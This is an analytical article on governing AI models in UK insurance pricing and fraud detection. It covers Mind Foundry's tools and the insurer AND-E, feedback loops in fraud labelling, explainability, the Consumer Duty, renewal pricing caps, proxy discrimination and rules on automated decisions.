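An insurer that uses a self-updating model therefore needs a named person who approves each version, tests that the version must pass, and a way to restore the previous one. Mind Foundry's *7 Steps for Scaling AI Governance in Insurance Pricing* advises insurers to set limits for monitoring and define who is accountable for each risk, but it does not explain who should approve an update. AND-E evidently expected testing to continue, since its chief underwriting officer, Nika Lee, said that models in use had to be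 "trained, enhanced and tested" to ensure they were accurate and unbiased. How AND-E divided this work between its staff and Motion is not public.

### Fraud that nobody investigates

Continuous learning depends on new labels, which in fraud detection come mainly from investigations. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) notes that investigators examine and label only a fraction of past claims. If the model's output also determines which claims they examine, it affects which new labels are available for training.

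Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 injury claims and 1,000 theft claims a year, and 5% of each are fraudulent. Its past investigations concentrated on injuries, so the model gives injury claims higher scores. Investigators only have time to check the 100 highest-scoring claims, and they find 20 frauds, all in injury claims. The next version is trained on 20 new examples of injury fraud and none of theft fraud. If the insurer also treats uninvestigated claims as honest, the training data gains 1,000 theft claims labelled honest, 50 of which were fraudulent. Each update makes the model underestimate theft fraud more, and frequent updates can make this happen sooner.

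In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign and Friedler proved mathematically that a similar loop can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but did not remove it. AND-E had a comparable outside source in national fraud databases, which could alert it to cases its own model had missed. This probably reduced the problem without solving it.

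Mind Foundry's closest answer to this question was active learning, in which the model selects the cases it would learn most from for experts to review. The company's *AI Model Training* argues that experts can correct a model's errors before they spread, and that involving a varied group of people reduces individual blind spots. The company also suggested that experts could give an opinion on a suspected fraud without waiting years for the final outcome.

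This helps most with claims that the model classifies with low confidence. The model misclassifies the theft claims in the example with high confidence, so uncertainty would not prompt a review of them. Mind Foundry did recommend that experts also review some confident predictions, but its example was of claims classified as fraudulent, not honest.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, choosing claims partly at random. Investigators would still open high-scoring claims most often, but every claim would have some chance of selection. If they opened 200 of 20,000 low-scoring claims at random and found 2 frauds, the insurer could estimate that the whole group contained about 200, although with so few cases the true number might be several times higher or lower. Investigators would also have examined 198 honest customers' claims. Neither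 AND-E nor Mind Foundry has described any such random checks.

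## Why did Mind Foundry say insurers need explainable AI, and what do UK rules require?

Mind Foundry argued that insurers need explainable models because customers, staff and regulators all need reasons for a price or a fraud flag. A model is explainable to the extent that people can learn why it gave a particular output. The company said insurers need explainability to meet UK rules, but the rules in force in December 2026 mostly concern results. Insurers must show that customers get good outcomes. They must also keep renewal quotes at or below the price for an equivalent new customer, avoid unlawful discrimination and let people challenge important automated decisions. Explanations help with much of this, but an insurer can correctly explain a price that still overcharges a group of customers.

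### The company's argument

Mind Foundry's early 2024 post *Why Insurance Pricing Needs AI Governance* begins with the history of pricing. Insurers used to estimate a customer's risk and add a percentage for commission, costs and profit. Comparison websites then forced them to predict their competitors' prices as well. They moved from generalised linear models to gradient boosting and began chaining several models, which made prices harder to explain.

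A chain of models can be hard to explain even if each model is clear. Suppose one model estimates that a driver will cost the insurer £400, and a second adds £60 because the driver seems unlikely to shop around. The driver's age and car might correctly explain the first model's estimate, but they don't explain the extra £60.

Mind Foundry's *The Consumer Duty and Its Implications for Insurers* argues that customers who understand their premium can make better financial decisions and will trust their insurer more. The article gives no data on this, and a customer who learns that their postcode adds £100 a year to their premium may be no happier. Staff and regulators have a more practical need for explanations, because they have to check whether a model is working properly.

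The stakes are higher for fraud because a flag suggests that the customer may have committed a crime, and the most serious offences under the Fraud Act 2006 carry up to ten years in prison. Mind Foundry concluded that an insurer must be able to explain a model's output to the customer and, if there is a prosecution, in court. However, an explanation of a score is not proof of fraud, and a court would need evidence about the claim itself. For example, if a model flags a claim because its phone number appears on two others, the three customers may share a house.

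Finally, the company argued that insurers should govern all their models together, since a large insurer may have hundreds. It compared AI to a car to distinguish governance from engineering operations and assurance. Operations are the mechanics, fuel and roads that keep the car moving; assurance is the MOT, Britain's regular roadworthiness test; and governance is the laws and management behind driving tests and MOTs. For a fraud model, operations would ensure it scores each batch on time, assurance would measure its accuracy and bias, and governance would determine who approves it and who is responsible for its effects on customers. On this definition, software such as Motion can only support governance.

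Insurers seem to have shared this interest in explanations. Mind Foundry's *AI Insights Unveiled* (2024) reports on workshops with nearly 40 insurance leaders, 61% of whom chose explainability as the most important feature of AI governance. No other option, including bias, got more than 12%. Mind Foundry ran the workshops and was selling governance software, so the survey was not neutral. Participants could choose only one feature, so many may have cared about bias too.

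### Why Mullins preferred the UK's approach

The UK has mostly left AI to each industry's existing regulator, while the EU has passed a general AI Act. In 2023, Mind Foundry's then chief executive, Brian Mullins, told Insurance Times that the UK's approach was "very pragmatic". He argued that insurance regulators already oversee statistical models of risk and can therefore judge what AI changes. He thought a government regulator was unlikely to know the technology well enough to regulate it well. He added in *UK has ‘right approach’ to AI versus EU’s legislation* that the real risks come from the use of AI, not the technology itself.

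That view is hard to reconcile with his company's warnings about "black box" models. If what matters is how a model is used, an opaque one should be acceptable when the insurer can show that customers are treated well.

Mind Foundry also overstated the reach of the EU AI Act in *The Impact of UK and EU AI Regulations on Insurers*, which describes insurance pricing in general as "high-risk". The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not motor insurance.

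### Which rules apply, and where the products help

Four sets of UK rules matter most for the pricing and fraud tools. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat customers, wrote the first two.

| Rule | Feature that would help | What remains the insurer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty: deliver good outcomes for retail customers | Motion's monitoring and bias checks | Define a good outcome, compare groups of customers and correct poor results |
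| Renewal pricing: charge no more than an equivalent new customer would pay | An editable price formula, to which staff could presumably add a cap | Find the right new-customer price for each renewal |
| Equality Act 2010: no unlawful discrimination | Bias checks and comparisons with alternative models | Find data on protected groups and justify any disadvantage |
| Data protection law: safeguards for significant automated decisions | Reasons for each score, and records of model versions | Inform customers, hear their objections and let a person change the decision |

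Buying the software would not transfer any of these duties to the supplier. Mind Foundry acknowledged this in its article on fraud, which says that "the buck will always stop with the insurer".

### Does the Consumer Duty require explainable models?

The Consumer Duty has applied to products on sale since 31 July 2023 and to closed products, which firms no longer sell but some customers still hold, since 31 July 2024. Mind Foundry's early-2024 post wrongly said that the Duty would take effect "on the 31st of July this year". An insurer that relied on the post might have thought it still had time to prepare, when the Duty had already covered motor policies on sale for several months. The post also suggested that the Duty was for larger firms, although it applies to firms of every size that serve retail customers. The company's later article on the Duty corrected the point about size but still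 gave July 2024 as the start date for both products on sale and closed products.

Under the Duty, firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers' financial objectives. They must also offer fair value and communicate in a way customers can understand. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by the FCA researchers Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, says firms have to "assess, test, understand and evidence" the outcomes their customers receive. If one group gets different outcomes from others, the firm must take appropriate action.

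The FCA's 2024 *AI Update* says the regulator's rules do not usually mandate or prohibit specific technologies. The requirement to communicate clearly means customers should understand what they are buying and what it costs, but not necessarily how a model calculated the price.

The law firm Herrington Carmichael reads the rules more strictly. Its *FCA Approach to AI* advises firms to ensure that AI decisions are explainable and that customers can contest them. In the foreword to the FCA's 2024 update, the regulator's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, wrote that complex models may require more focus on explainability, testing and validation. FOW (2026) reported in June that the FCA was discussing explainability with firms.

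The Duty is best understood as requiring evidence of good outcomes, and explainability is one useful way to get it. An insurer that finds a poor outcome has to learn the cause, which is easier when staff can interpret the model. But an opaque model could satisfy the Duty if its results are thoroughly checked, and even a simple GLM might not without such checks.

Mind Foundry also warned that insurers risked large fines. Its examples were a £107 million FCA fine against Santander for failures in anti-money-laundering controls and an Italian fine against Deliveroo for how it managed its riders. Neither fine concerned insurance pricing, and Mind Foundry conceded in its post that no UK insurer had yet been fined for lack of transparency.

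### The FCA's position in late 2026

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing rules. In July 2026 it published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, by its executive director Sheldon Mills, which recommended that the FCA monitor the move towards autonomous models and adapt its frameworks. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the Consumer Duty to stay unchanged, with more clarity on how it applies to autonomous AI.

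On 19 October the FCA then published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says the main subjects are the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm expects supervisors to look more closely at how companies use AI and advises companies to have their evidence ready.

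The guidance also warns about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). This is relevant to AND-E, which got its models from an outside supplier until its own group agreed to take over the team. Bringing the team into the group may reduce the risk, but AND-E's managers still need to understand the models well enough to question them.

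The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November, setting out expectations for AI products that can act on a user's behalf. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must communicate transparently about these products. The expectations matter less for Mind Foundry's tools, which mainly ranked cases or suggested prices for staff to use.

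### A true explanation of an unfair price

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits insurers from setting prices by ethnicity. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the insurer can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Pricing by postcode can put an ethnic group at such a disadvantage if its members tend to live in the same areas. Treating a group worse through a stand-in like this is called proxy discrimination.

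Mind Foundry's early-2024 post told insurers to show that their pricing relied on "unprotected customer characteristics", but some uses of protected characteristics are lawful. Age is a protected characteristic and a standard pricing factor, and insurers may charge customers of different ages different prices if they can show that the differences reflect risk. Drivers aged 17–24 paid an average of £1,019 in the data that Barakov and colleagues studied.

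The following hypothetical case shows why an explanation cannot settle whether a price is fair:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | £600 | £750 |
| Expected claims | £480 | £500 |
| Price per £1 of expected claims | £1.25 | £1.50 |

A customer in group B asks why the price is so high. The insurer enters a different postcode, sees the price fall sharply and correctly answers that postcode is the reason. But group B pays £150 more for only £20 of extra expected claims. If group B paid the same price per pound of expected claims as group A, its average price would be £625. Nobody could discover this from an explanation of one customer's price, however accurate, so the insurer has to compare prices and costs for the two groups.

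The gap may be lawful. The insurer may have other costs in those areas, or too little data to estimate the risk precisely. The insurer would still need to investigate the gap, and to justify it if it disadvantages a protected group.

The comparison can also miss a problem because a model estimates the expected claims. If the model wrongly predicted £600 of claims for group B, whose real claims averaged £500, both groups would appear to pay £1.25 per pound of expected claims. Insurers should therefore check actual claims too.

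### What the FCA found about ethnicity and price

Barakov and colleagues made a similar comparison using 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024, supplied by insurers with 57% of the motor market. Since insurers don't collect customers' ethnicity, the researchers used census data for local areas of about 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then adjusted prices for expected claims, age, type of area and policy features.

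Most of the difference disappeared after the adjustment. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds, the difference was almost £300 before the adjustment. Afterwards, the unexplained part was £28 of an average £627 premium, or about 4.5%. In Ipswich, where the share is 6%, the unexplained part was £4 of £356.

Other studies have found larger gaps. Citizens Advice found a difference of £307 among 20,495 people who had sought debt advice, but it could not account for location or claims costs. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) describes over 1,000 quotes that University of Bristol researchers obtained for the same 40-year-old woman and car at different addresses. Drivers in more deprived areas paid 15–20% extra that the researchers could not link directly to the risk factors they studied. That result concerns deprivation, not ethnicity, and insurers may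 have known of risks that the researchers could not measure.

The FCA study is the best evidence on ethnicity because it includes insurers' costs, but those costs are the insurers' own estimates. The researchers could not repeat the main analysis with actual claims because 53% of the values were missing or zero. Their result makes a large, market-wide ethnicity penalty, beyond what expected claims explain, unlikely. It doesn't show that any particular insurer's prices are fair, because a market average could hide one company's unfair prices.

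The study also shows how hard it is to use bias-checking software. Mind Foundry's article on the Duty claimed that an insurer could use Motion to check whether discriminatory factors had raised a customer's premium. That check is straightforward if the model uses a forbidden factor directly, but to find a proxy for ethnicity, the insurer would first need ethnicity data, perhaps by matching postcodes to the census as the FCA did.

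The company also said Motion could identify alternative models that performed equally well without risks such as discrimination. This is plausible because two models with similar accuracy can make different errors for different groups, though staff would still have to decide which differences matter.

Explanations become more useful once a comparison has revealed a gap. In the hypothetical case, staff who know that postcode is responsible can reduce its effect and measure how this changes accuracy and each group's prices. Explanations also reveal simple mistakes, such as a driving conviction recorded against the wrong person.

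The headline results that AND-E and Mind Foundry published cover fraud detection, savings and customer retention. They do not compare prices or fraud flags between groups of customers, though AND-E may have done so privately. The share of honest claims that the fraud model flagged in each area would be informative. If it flagged 1% of honest claims in one area and 3% in another, honest customers in the second area would be three times as likely to face an investigation.

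### Applying the renewal cap

Citizens Advice had complained about the "loyalty penalty", and in May 2021 the FCA banned insurers from raising home and motor insurance prices for existing customers year after year. Since January 2022, a renewal quote may not exceed what the insurer would charge a new customer with the same risk and cover who buys through the same channel. Cash incentives reduce the new-customer price, so a £500 offer with £30 cashback counts as £470.

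In the earlier pricing example, the customer had an expected cost of £400, and the most profitable renewal price was £500. If an equivalent new customer would pay £470, the insurer can't charge £500, even if it can explain every pound. The example gave a 60% chance of renewal at £500 and 80% at £450. If the chance changes evenly between those prices, it is 72% at £470, and the expected margin is:

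0.72 × (£470 − £400) = £50.40

This is below the £60 margin at £500 but above the £40 margin at £450, so the insurer would choose £470. It could instead raise its new-customer price to £500, but would then risk losing business on comparison websites.

The rule does not limit how much a price can rise from year to year. A customer who paid £420 last year may receive a £470 quote if new customers would pay the same. An insurer could use Mind Foundry's renewal model to choose a price below the cap, but could not exceed the cap even if the model predicted that a customer would accept a higher price.

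### When customers can challenge a decision

Data protection law comes closest to supporting Mind Foundry's case for explanations. Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that UK law required organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of automated decisions.

Until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules, a firm could make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement only in limited cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. According to GLACIS (2026), the new rules date from 5 February 2026. Firms can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human review on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

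A decision counts as significant only if it has a legal or similarly serious effect. A rejected claim would probably qualify, though an ordinary quote is less clear. Adding a few pounds to the price would be unlikely to qualify, but refusing to cover a driver might, since drivers must have insurance.

AND-E's investigators decided whether to pursue the claims that its fraud model ranked highly, so the tool probably fell outside these rules. That depends on whether the investigators examined the claims, because approving every high score without doing so would not be meaningful involvement.

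Where the rules do apply, a customer needs enough information to make a useful objection. A customer who learns that a shared phone number caused the suspicion, and not just that the model gave the claim a high score, can explain that the number belongs to a relative. The reasons in AND-E's dashboard could have helped staff give customers that detail, and Motion's version records could have shown which model produced the score. Someone at the insurer would still have to listen to the customer and have the authority to pay the claim.
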